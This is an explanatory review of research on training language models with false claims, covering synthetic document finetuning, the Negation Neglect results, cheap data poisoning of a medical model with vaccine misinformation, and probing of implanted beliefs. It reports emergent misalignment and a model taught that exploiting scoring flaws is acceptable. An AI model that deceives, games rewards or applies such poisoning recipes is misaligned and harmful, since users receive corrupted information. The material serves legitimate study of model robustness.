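# Training language models on false beliefs, poor text and their own output: effects on reasoning, coherence and calibration

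## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, and then on smaller collections picked for a purpose. Some of that writing is false, some is badly reasoned, and some is the output of earlier models. Researchers also deliberately train models on false statements to test how far they can change what a model treats as fact. All such training teaches particular errors, but it is harder to tell whether it also makes the model reason worse about other things, contradict itself, express too much or too little confidence in its answers, or behave badly.

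Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, expressed the worry in its most popular form in an interview with the Indian investor and podcast host Nikhil Kamath on 30 November 2025. He said that forcing an AI to believe untrue things can make it "go insane". An AI that learns from the internet will absorb propaganda, he argued, and then "have trouble reasoning because these lies are incompatible with reality" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He paraphrased Voltaire as saying that people who believe absurdities can commit atrocities, and gave the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to bring the astronauts to an alien monolith without telling them what it was. On Musk's reading, HAL concluded that it had to bring them there dead.

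These are separate worries. A model full of propaganda has false beliefs, whereas HAL knows the truth and goes wrong when it has to hide it. The Voltaire line doesn't require any failure of reasoning, since a person can reason faultlessly from an absurd premise to a terrible act. ThePrint's *5 explosive predictions that Elon Musk made on Nikhil Kamath’s podcast* reduced the passage to a different claim, that AI could go crazy if lied to. Musk came closer to a testable argument in 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he warned against programming an AI to lie or to have "axioms that are incompatible".

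### Why a false fact may not stay alone

The argument behind that phrase is that facts are connected, so anyone who accepts a false claim must either accept its consequences, which spreads the error, or reject them, which makes their beliefs inconsistent.

Gravity makes a good example, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on this very falsehood. In reality the pull between two bodies falls with the square of the distance, so that doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force. Suppose someone believes that it falls with the cube. For a planet moving at speed v on a circular orbit of radius r, the Sun's pull has to supply the acceleration v²/r. Under the false law that gives v²/r = k/r³, where k is a constant, so v = √k/r. The period is the circumference divided by the speed:

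T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√k

The period therefore grows as r². If distance is measured in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun and time in Earth years, the constant is 1. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year should last 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years. Astronomers observe 11.9, which matches the true law (5.2 to the power 1.5). The predicted year for Mercury is too short, at 55 days instead of 88.

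The believer must now give up the observation, the law or consistency. Adding an assumption, such as an unknown force that makes up the difference, doesn't avoid this choice. The force would have to act on every planet in just the right amount, so the believer would have rebuilt the inverse-square law under another name. Slocum and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they prepared their training material. For example, the length of Earth's year might change under the false law, or some mechanism might preserve it. They dealt with such questions by writing, for each false fact, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it is true.

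The harm a falsehood does should then depend on how many other beliefs rely on it. A model could believe another of their implanted claims, that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, and get very little else wrong.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised a different problem when he pointed out to Musk that Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics while working in systems built on falsehood. Musk answered that being stuck in a system does not mean believing in it. That may be true of many of these scientists, but it is hard to reconcile with the HAL story. If people can profess falsehoods for years and still do good physics because they privately know better, then saying what one does not believe is fairly harmless to reasoning. Any harm it does must be to something else, perhaps conduct.

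### Contradictions in logic and in a predictor

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. This rule is called the principle of explosion. Suppose a believer accepts both "Jupiter's year lasts 27 Earth years" and its denial. From the first it follows that either Jupiter's year lasts 27 Earth years or the Moon is cheese, because an "or" statement is true whenever one side is. The denial rules out the first side, so the Moon is cheese. The same argument works for any other statement.

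A contradiction would ruin a program that stored its beliefs as a list of sentences and drew every valid conclusion from them, but a language model has no such list and no rule requiring it to draw every conclusion. It computes probabilities for the next word given the text so far, and training fits those probabilities to what people write, which is already full of contradictions. When two claims conflict, the model usually gives some probability to each, or gives one answer in one context and the other elsewhere. The gravity model of Slocum and colleagues, for instance, used the inverse-cube law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text.

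So there is no logical reason to expect general collapse. A weaker effect is still possible, in which a model trained on conflicting material reasons from whichever piece the prompt happens to trigger. Only experiments can show the extent of this effect.

### How training changes a model

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "aardvark".

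Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A token predicted with probability 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one predicted with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If nine recipes in ten give one oven temperature and the tenth gives another, and nothing in the context tells them apart, the average loss is lowest when the model assigns the two temperatures probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

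Surprise affects how strongly the model learns from a token. A training step pushes up the output score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so in this example the surprising token gets about five times the push of the expected one. A false statement about a familiar fact is surprising and changes the weights strongly, but so does a true statement about something unexpected, which makes the effects of falsity hard to isolate.

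Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often with the same loss. Many experimenters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves a great deal of computation but also limits how training can change the model, so a finding of no harm with LoRA may not hold for training that alters every weight.

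In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check. A model trained this way learns to give answers that score well, whether or not they are true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe training on human ratings as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

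### What "belief" can mean for a model

Some critics hold that a program that only predicts sequences cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, a model might track the truth because that helps it predict text.

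Whether any model does is an empirical matter, and they propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the verdict but negating the sentence reverses it. The same method of reading it should work across subjects, from cities to numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output.

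The usual tool for examining a model's internal processing is the linear probe. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher collects activations for statements known to be true or false and fits a simple classifier, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A statement with a high total is classified as true. Slocum and colleagues fitted their standard probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied them to the facts they had implanted.

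Probes can learn to detect something other than truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect truth well but had learned from sentences without negation. On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut accuracy from above 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give.

One can also stay outside the model and ask whether attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three settings, such as deciding whether a patient needs screening for kidney disease, and put 16 questions about every case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case they then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and required the chance of a "yes"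 decision to rise with it:

ln[P(yes)/(1 − P(yes))] = α + β ln[z/(1 − z)], with β > 0

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put held-out answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models scored much lower. With the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability directly is a fairly good measure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying, similarly looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions, and larger models pass its consistency checks more often. However, Smolin and Wilder studied ordinary uncertainty, and a model's answers may be less consistent when it has been trained on a claim that contradicts its earlier knowledge.

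For implanted claims, Slocum and colleagues use a stricter concept, belief depth. They ask whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents ordinary knowledge. Challenging the model matters because its first answer can be misleading. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept false facts supplied in their instructions. They maintained those facts better than a model without this training given the same instructions, but abandoned them when challenged repeatedly in a longer conversation.

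The measures can also disagree. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong answers to questions in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The models then gave wrong answers to open questions, but still put more probability on the right answers in multiple-choice versions. A truth probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. A model belief is best defined as a claim the model treats as true, judged by its answers, probabilities and activations. When these disagree, it is better to report the disagreement than to treat one measure as the real belief.

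### Four things that could go wrong

"Insane" could refer to any of four outcomes, and a model can get worse on one while staying the same on the others.

Capability is accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, question answering or writing code. Coherence is the degree to which a model's answers, across samples and contexts, could all belong to one agent. The orbit example shows that a model can have one without the other. A model that adopts the inverse-cube law and gives Jupiter a year of 27 Earth years is coherent but bad at astronomy. If it recites the false law but still answers 11.9, its answer is correct but incoherent with the law it stated.

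Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Take 100 questions. On 60 of them a model claims 90% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%, a gap of 15 points. On the other 40 it claims 60% and gets 26 right, or 65%, a gap of 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives the expected calibration error:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points

The model got 71 of the 100 questions right. If it had reported 71% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have shown which answers were more likely to be right. Low calibration error is useful, but a model can achieve it and still get many answers wrong.

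Conduct is whether the model deceives or harms people, or encourages others to. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can lead to broad harmful or deceptive behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw this in their models trained on wrong answers, but the models lost little general capability, so their test scores alone would not have revealed it.

### The control that a claim about falsity needs

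Suppose a model scores 80% on a mathematics test, and 74% after fine-tuning on false documents. The falsehoods may not account for all six points, because fine-tuning also narrows the range of topics, changes the style of the text and alters the weights, any of which can lower accuracy. If the same training with true documents brings the score down to 75%, falsity accounts for one point. Repeated training on model output can also make a model lose rare words and facts, even if every sentence is true. This is one form of what researchers call model collapse.

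The control is to train on true documents that match the false ones in number, style and length, so that only the claim differs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built matched datasets like this for 12 recent events, one giving the real outcome and the other a false one. Models trained on the false versions gave concerning answers to unrelated questions more often than the original model did, while models trained on the true versions gave them about as often as the original. Slocum and colleagues took a similar precaution with probes, implanting 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising material from synthetic documents.

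Even in a well-matched pair, the true and false versions differ in surprise as well as in truth, because the true version usually agrees with what the model learned earlier and the false version contradicts it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts its prior knowledge from a false fact. Belief-forcing is training a model to accept or assert a claim that its earlier training contradicts. The claim can be true, as when a settled result is overturned after the model's data ends. To attribute harm to falsity itself, an experimenter would also need to test true content that contradicts the model's earlier training. If that content did as much harm as the false content, the cause would be the conflict with earlier training, and developers would have to worry about accurate corrections as well as falsehoods.

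## What a model learns from false text

The training loss doesn't depend on whether a text is true, so a model does best by predicting what each kind of writer would say. Knowing an astronomer's opinion of horoscopes doesn't help it continue a passage that begins "As every astrologer knows, people born in late July are". A model that can continue both an astrologer's column and an astronomer's lecture predicts web text better than one that knows only astronomy.

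So a model can learn false text without losing the truth. The difficulty comes when a user asks a plain question and the prompt doesn't indicate whose answer to give. The model's answer then depends heavily on how the errors were arranged in the training text.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A model with a low loss is also a good compressor. A program that uses the model's predictions can store a token with predicted probability p in about −log₂ p bits, which is the loss −ln p in different units. Counting bits is therefore a simple way to compare how much different kinds of error add to the loss.

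A training text might contain 1,000 algebra problems that each appear twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. In the first version of this text, each wrong answer is drawn separately at random from 16 plausible slips. A model that has learned algebra but can't distinguish the two copies does best by giving the right answer a probability of 1/2 and each slip 1/32. Encoding a right answer then takes 1 bit and a wrong one 5 bits, so the 2,000 answers take 6,000 bits.

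In the second version, all the wrong answers come from one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Once the model has learned that rule, it can work out the wrong answer as easily as the right one, and it gives each a probability of 1/2. The 2,000 answers now take 2,000 bits to encode, plus a few more, needed only once, to store the rule.

The correct answer gets half of the probability in both versions. But if we take only the most probable answer, the first model is right every time, because the correct answer is 16 times as probable as any single error. In the second model, the right and wrong answers are equally probable, so this method doesn't favor the right one.

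Researchers had already seen random errors average out in this way in image classifiers. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took images of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. On average, 11 of every 101 labels were right and each of the nine wrong digits accounted for 10. That small lead was enough for their best network to classify 91% of clean test images correctly. The random labels pushed the weights in different directions and roughly cancelled, leaving a small push towards the right answer. The network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

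Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks, given enough data, can reach the best possible accuracy when errors are spread evenly, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. Beyond that limit, the right label is no longer the most common one. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and 89% of the labels in the noisiest digit set were wrong. If errors are concentrated on a few labels, a wrong label becomes the most common at a lower error rate. When Rolnick and colleagues biased the noise towards particular wrong digits, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

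### Does training favour the truth itself?

A language model might rank right answers first and also give them a higher probability than their share of the training data. This could happen if the model has limited capacity and learns the compact true rule but not the slips. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this idea by training small transformer language models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Half of the solutions were correct. In one condition, each incorrect solution contained a random slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, all incorrect solutions to the same type of problem followed the same false rule.

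The first version of the paper compared each right solution with a single wrong one. With random errors, the smallest model gave the right solution the higher probability in 83% of pairs, but with a coherent false rule it did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it first appeared that training favours truth over random error. In the algebra example, a model that gives the truth only half of the probability would still rate it above any single random slip, because the slips share the other half.

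The revised version, retitled *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, therefore adds up the probability of every error that could have appeared. By this measure, correct solutions held 59.0% of the probability in a model with 86 million weights; the pairwise comparison had given 77.6%. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the same data, but on a second dataset, models with 12 million weights or more did. Correct solutions had no advantage over a coherent false rule in either dataset. When the 86-million-weight models wrote their own solutions, the models trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule.

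Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system takes longer to describe. Adding more false rules and choosing among them at random did not raise the share held by right solutions. The preference depended instead on whether the model could predict the error. In a further test, each wrong product was the right one plus one of ten fixed offsets. When a digit visible in the problem determined the offset, a model with 3.08 billion weights gave right answers 43.7% of the probability, compared with 56.6% when the errors were unpredictable. The lower figure may partly reflect a weaker grasp of the arithmetic, since the models trained on predictable errors still gave the right answer more probability than the particular wrong answer in the training text.

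This differs from Musk's worry about incompatible axioms. In another of Krestnikov's conditions, the false rules contradicted each other. Addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low, so the two operations no longer undid each other. The smallest model still preferred the truth in only 49% of pairs. A model can therefore fail to prefer the truth over false rules that are easy to predict, even when those rules contradict each other.

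The experiments cover mostly formal mathematics, and their largest model is far smaller than commercial ones. They also didn't measure compression, so the revised paper treats it as an interpretation of the results. The result for coherent errors is the firmer one, because it held at every size tested and also when the false rule consistently swapped names in Wikipedia articles. One single-rule test, built differently, was an exception, with 55.6% accuracy. In real training data, the danger would be a false claim that many writers repeat in the same way, since unrelated mistakes would mostly cancel out.

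### Frequency and subject

When the false version is as predictable as the true one, models prefer whichever is more common in the training data. When 40% of the training solutions were correct and 60% followed one false rule, Krestnikov's models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 20% were correct, they preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

The effect of false text on a model's answer to a particular question probably depends on its share of the texts on that subject, so even very small amounts could matter. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a *Nature Medicine* study by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's main figures. Replacing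 one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 generated articles that cost five US dollars to make.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) notes that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. This is consistent with damage limited to the one subject the false articles covered, since a model can pass a general medical examination while giving worse advice about vaccines. It fits poorly with the idea that false training data makes a model unable to reason, though a standard benchmark could miss a subtler loss.

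### Learning which sources to trust

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because models often give correct answers even where popular myths are common. They may learn to use other cues. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that when texts conflict, models tend to favor the one with features usually found in text that agrees with most of the data. The researchers could create new preferences and erase old ones by changing how often a feature appeared in such text. This suggests that models learn the preference from the data, and that it does not necessarily favor true text.

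*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) describes a cleaner test. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of the aliases and questions about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"), and definitions with the second tag contradicted them.

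The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with no questions attached. When asked about the new aliases, the model made more use of definitions that carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded this, and the tags had no prior meaning, so the model must have learned to do it in the first round. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text.

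One proposed mechanism involves the direction in which each training step moves the weights. After the first round, a step on a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in a direction more similar to that of a step on the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. With the unreliable tag, the two directions were less similar, so the model could learn to reproduce the definition without using it elsewhere.

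The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. On direct questions about who an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. It is also unclear how much such cues matter with realistic documents. A commenter on the forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* noted that Slocum and colleagues found a source's apparent reliability made little difference when they implanted beliefs. The post's author replied that both experiments used far less text than pre-training does.

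### Grouping truthful and untruthful authors

No single source is right about everything, so a general notion of truth would have to connect many sources. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models connect them by grouping authors. Writers who are reliable about medicine may share a style and many beliefs with writers who are reliable about economics. A model that recognises the group from a few sentences can better predict the rest of the text, including claims on subjects it has not seen that writer discuss.

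If this is right, training on false answers should make a model less truthful about unrelated subjects. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the model Alpaca on questions that invite popular misconceptions, using true answers in one run and false answers in another. They then tested it on questions from the same collection that were factually unrelated to the training questions. An automatic judge rated 39% of the original model's answers truthful. Training on true answers raised this to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%.

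Both runs used the same questions, which helps to isolate the effect of false answers. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The model might instead have learned to answer "no", which is often correct in this collection. On a separate set of misconceptions, scores from human raters rose only from 54% to 59% after truthful training, which is within the margin of error, but fell to 31% after untruthful training. The evidence that false answers do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that true ones help.

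To see what the training data contributed, the researchers also trained small transformers on equations from imaginary authors. Every operation had two meanings, one arbitrarily chosen as true, and each author tended to use one or the other. In one dataset, some authors were truthful about all the operations, and the model predicted that a new author who was truthful about three operations would be truthful about a fourth. In the other dataset, different authors were truthful about different operations, with no group truthful about all of them. The model trained on this data predicted that even the most truthful new author would get the fourth operation wrong.

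The choice of "true" meaning was arbitrary, so the small models had learned to group certain authors together. A group of authors who shared falsehoods would be just as easy to learn, so this theory has the same weakness as the one based on compression. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found a related effect in a one-layer transformer. When true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, the model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned an internal distinction between true and false, because identifying the kind of passage helped it predict the next claim.

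In the equation experiment, Joshi and colleagues could use linear probes to recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever kind of author the equation came from. The small model seemed to compute both answers and then select one. If larger models work the same way, fine-tuning on false answers could change which answer a model selects without removing its knowledge of the true one.

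### Text that carries a warning

The most direct cue to reliability is a statement that the text is false. In 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues described a failure of models to use this cue, which they call Negation Neglect. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end warning that the story was fabricated.

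Researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each false claim, using documents that contained both the claim and warnings about it. They then asked each copy 50 questions. On average, the share of answers that reflected belief in the claim rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. The warnings had almost no effect, since the share rose to 92.4% when the documents had none. Even placing a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not prevent the models from learning to believe it.

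The model could understand the warnings, so the failure is in what it stores during training. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the belief rate was only 15.3%. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How language models process negation*, similarly found that two smaller models have internal mechanisms that handle negation, mainly by building a representation of the whole negated phrase.

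Belief depended heavily on how the documents worded the denial. It fell to 39.9% when they also gave the correct facts, such as the name of the real winner. When the denial was part of the claim's own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. Labels other than "false" worked no better than the warnings. With a smaller Qwen model, belief rose above 97% even when the documents called the claim fiction or gave it a 3% probability of being true.

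The loss function may be part of the explanation. When the warning is separate, training still rewards the model for predicting each sentence about Sheeran's victory, and storing the victory as a fact makes those sentences easier to predict. When the sentence itself says he "did not win", the model also has to predict the word "not". In a short follow-up experiment that supports this account, the researchers put a description of the claim in the prompt, excluded that description from the loss, and trained the model to produce the full document after it. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the information from the prompt and did not need to store it.

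Mayne, McKinney and colleagues also tested whether a model could fit the documents without believing them. They trained on the documents together with 150 questions whose answers denied the claim or left it out. The model learned to deny the claim, and it predicted unseen documents of the same kind as well as a model that believed it (both had a loss of 1.12). But when they removed the questions and continued training, belief quickly returned. The researchers describe this as a bias towards representing claims as true, and they do not settle what causes it.

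Warnings can also fail to stop a model from learning harmful behavior. The team trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved harmfully, each with a note that the model should not respond this way. One Qwen model became misaligned about as often as it did when trained without the notes, but not all the other models showed this effect.

These results count against the idea that models have a strong, general ability to discount unreliable text. Models may still have a weaker ability, or one that depends more on style and agreement with other documents than on explicit labels. They can identify Harry Potter as fiction, for instance, but pre-training includes many documents that discuss the books as books, which provide much more information than a warning label. In the Negation Neglect experiments, researchers fine-tuned models with LoRA on many documents about a single claim.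 Training on a mix of labelled falsehoods about many subjects might teach a model what the labels mean, but the researchers' small test of this gave mixed to negative results.

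## Implanting a false belief with synthetic documents

Researchers taught models the false stories about Ed Sheeran and Queen Elizabeth II through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). In SDF, researchers choose a false claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that assume it is true, and fine-tune another model on them. Because they know exactly which falsehood they added, they can compare the model before and after fine-tuning and look for damage unrelated to the claim.

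### From one claim to 40,000 documents

One false claim used by Slocum and colleagues is that cakes bake best at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). They start by describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences, so that thousands of documents can agree on the details. In one training text, for instance, the high heat gives a cake a perfect dark crust and makes it rise quickly and evenly.

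A language model then lists kinds of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and proposes specific documents of each kind. It writes these documents, then criticises and revises each one. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all. Generating them costs $16 to $80 per claim, depending on the model.

A model trained on these documents alone tends to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this problem by mixing in 40,000 ordinary web documents and by starting every synthetic document with the same short tag, which they excluded from the loss. The model could then learn to write about 450°F ovens when it saw the tag rather than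 everywhere. Belief in the claim stayed strong, but the final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Slocum and colleagues applied this recipe to the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. They used LoRA and usually implanted one claim in each copy of the model. Their 24 claims fall into four classes. Some concern events after the model's training data ends, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, so nothing the model learned earlier contradicts them. Others are false accounts of events the model could have read about, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" claims, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity,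 contradict basic knowledge.

The researchers compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. The first was prompting, for which they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly to replace one fact with another. AlphaEdit handles only short statements, so they split each description into single sentences and edited those in.

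### Using the claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the cake model had only memorised the false claim or would also use it, by setting tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

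Both SDF and prompting usually led models to use the false claim in these tasks, but they worked less well for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Some SDF beliefs affected answers to distantly related questions. The false law of gravity, for example, changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The beliefs also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

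For recent events, the researchers picked surprising real ones, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and their false versions said that these had not happened. The original model had no information about the events, so it already gave many answers that fitted the false versions. The scores for these events therefore need to be interpreted with some care.

Prompted models often abandoned the false claim when the researchers challenged them, whereas SDF models mostly kept it, and some defended it with details from the invented world. Egregious claims were again the least secure. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. In a third, Claude argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

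Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. None of the methods consistently reduced belief, even with instructions to look for contradictions with other facts the model had learned. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still concluded that 450°F was right.

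The model switched between the true claim and the false one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched to the truth when the false claim was egregious and to the falsehood when it was more plausible. The researchers suggest that current training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question established beliefs. If so, a model can reason at length from a false premise without correcting it or becoming incoherent.

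### Two laws of gravity in one model

The clearest contradiction came from the gravity model, which used the inverse-cube law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a passage. No single agent could sincerely give both answers, so the model is incoherent across contexts.

The gravity model must have kept some knowledge of the true law after fine-tuning, which changed when the model used that knowledge. The request did tell the model that something in the passage was false, and the model could have picked the strangest claim. But the same request seldom exposed the more plausible falsehoods, so the hint was not enough by itself.

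The training documents may explain the split. They present the inverse-cube law as established and apply it, which trains the model to do the same when it answers physics questions. A request to find errors looks more like the corrections and marked exercises in pre-training data, where the inverse-square law helps the model predict the text that follows. This explanation is untested, but it fits how a model trained to predict text handles conflicting material.

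Asked to calculate the length of Jupiter's year, such a model might answer 27 Earth years, then correctly explain why the law it used is wrong when asked to check the calculation. The check would help only because the implanted belief is weak. A model that believed the cake claim more firmly would probably judge its own wrong answer correct.

### What the activations show

A model can assert a claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's activations. Their standard probes, fitted on ordinary true and false statements, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The exceptions were again the most egregious claims. However, the probes gave similar results for prompted models, which often dropped the claim when challenged. When a probe classifies a claim as true, that is therefore weak evidence that the belief will last.

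For a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Linear probes, at least, could not distinguish those falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

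A probe's ability to detect an implanted belief does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one probe relied on features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe might have picked up on their style.

A belief can also pass the behavioural tests yet affect what a model learns next less than expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach a model that exploiting flaws in how a task is scored is acceptable. The model expressed this view in related tasks and defended it when challenged, but the belief did not change what the model learned from later training the way the same idea did when placed in the prompt. They had more success implanting a new association than overriding an existing one.

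### What makes a claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues started one set of experiments with poor documents, which contradicted the description in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders where names should have been. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly raised belief substantially, while making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. The original Llama model rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers.

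The importance of consistency fits the results of the experiments on false mathematical rules, because when documents contradict each other about the false world, there is no single version of it for the model to learn.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the questions were direct, but varied documents worked much better on tasks that required the model to apply the claim. The model usually began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more documents increased belief most for egregious claims.

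The best predictor of success was the claim's plausibility to the original model, measured by the probability the model gave to false answers on multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of later belief. The model's own ratings of the claim's plausibility were less predictive.

Warnings that the documents were false reduced belief only in egregious claims, much as in the Negation Neglect experiments. One version prevented belief entirely by training the model on conversations in which the instructions described the false world, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to copy from the instructions, as in the Negation Neglect follow-up.

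These results complicate Musk's argument. A falsehood should harm reasoning most when it conflicts with much of what the model has learned, but such falsehoods are the least firmly implanted. Plausible falsehoods integrate well, partly because they contradict little. A blatant falsehood can still produce wrong answers, as it did in the gravity model, but its effect depends heavily on how the question is worded.

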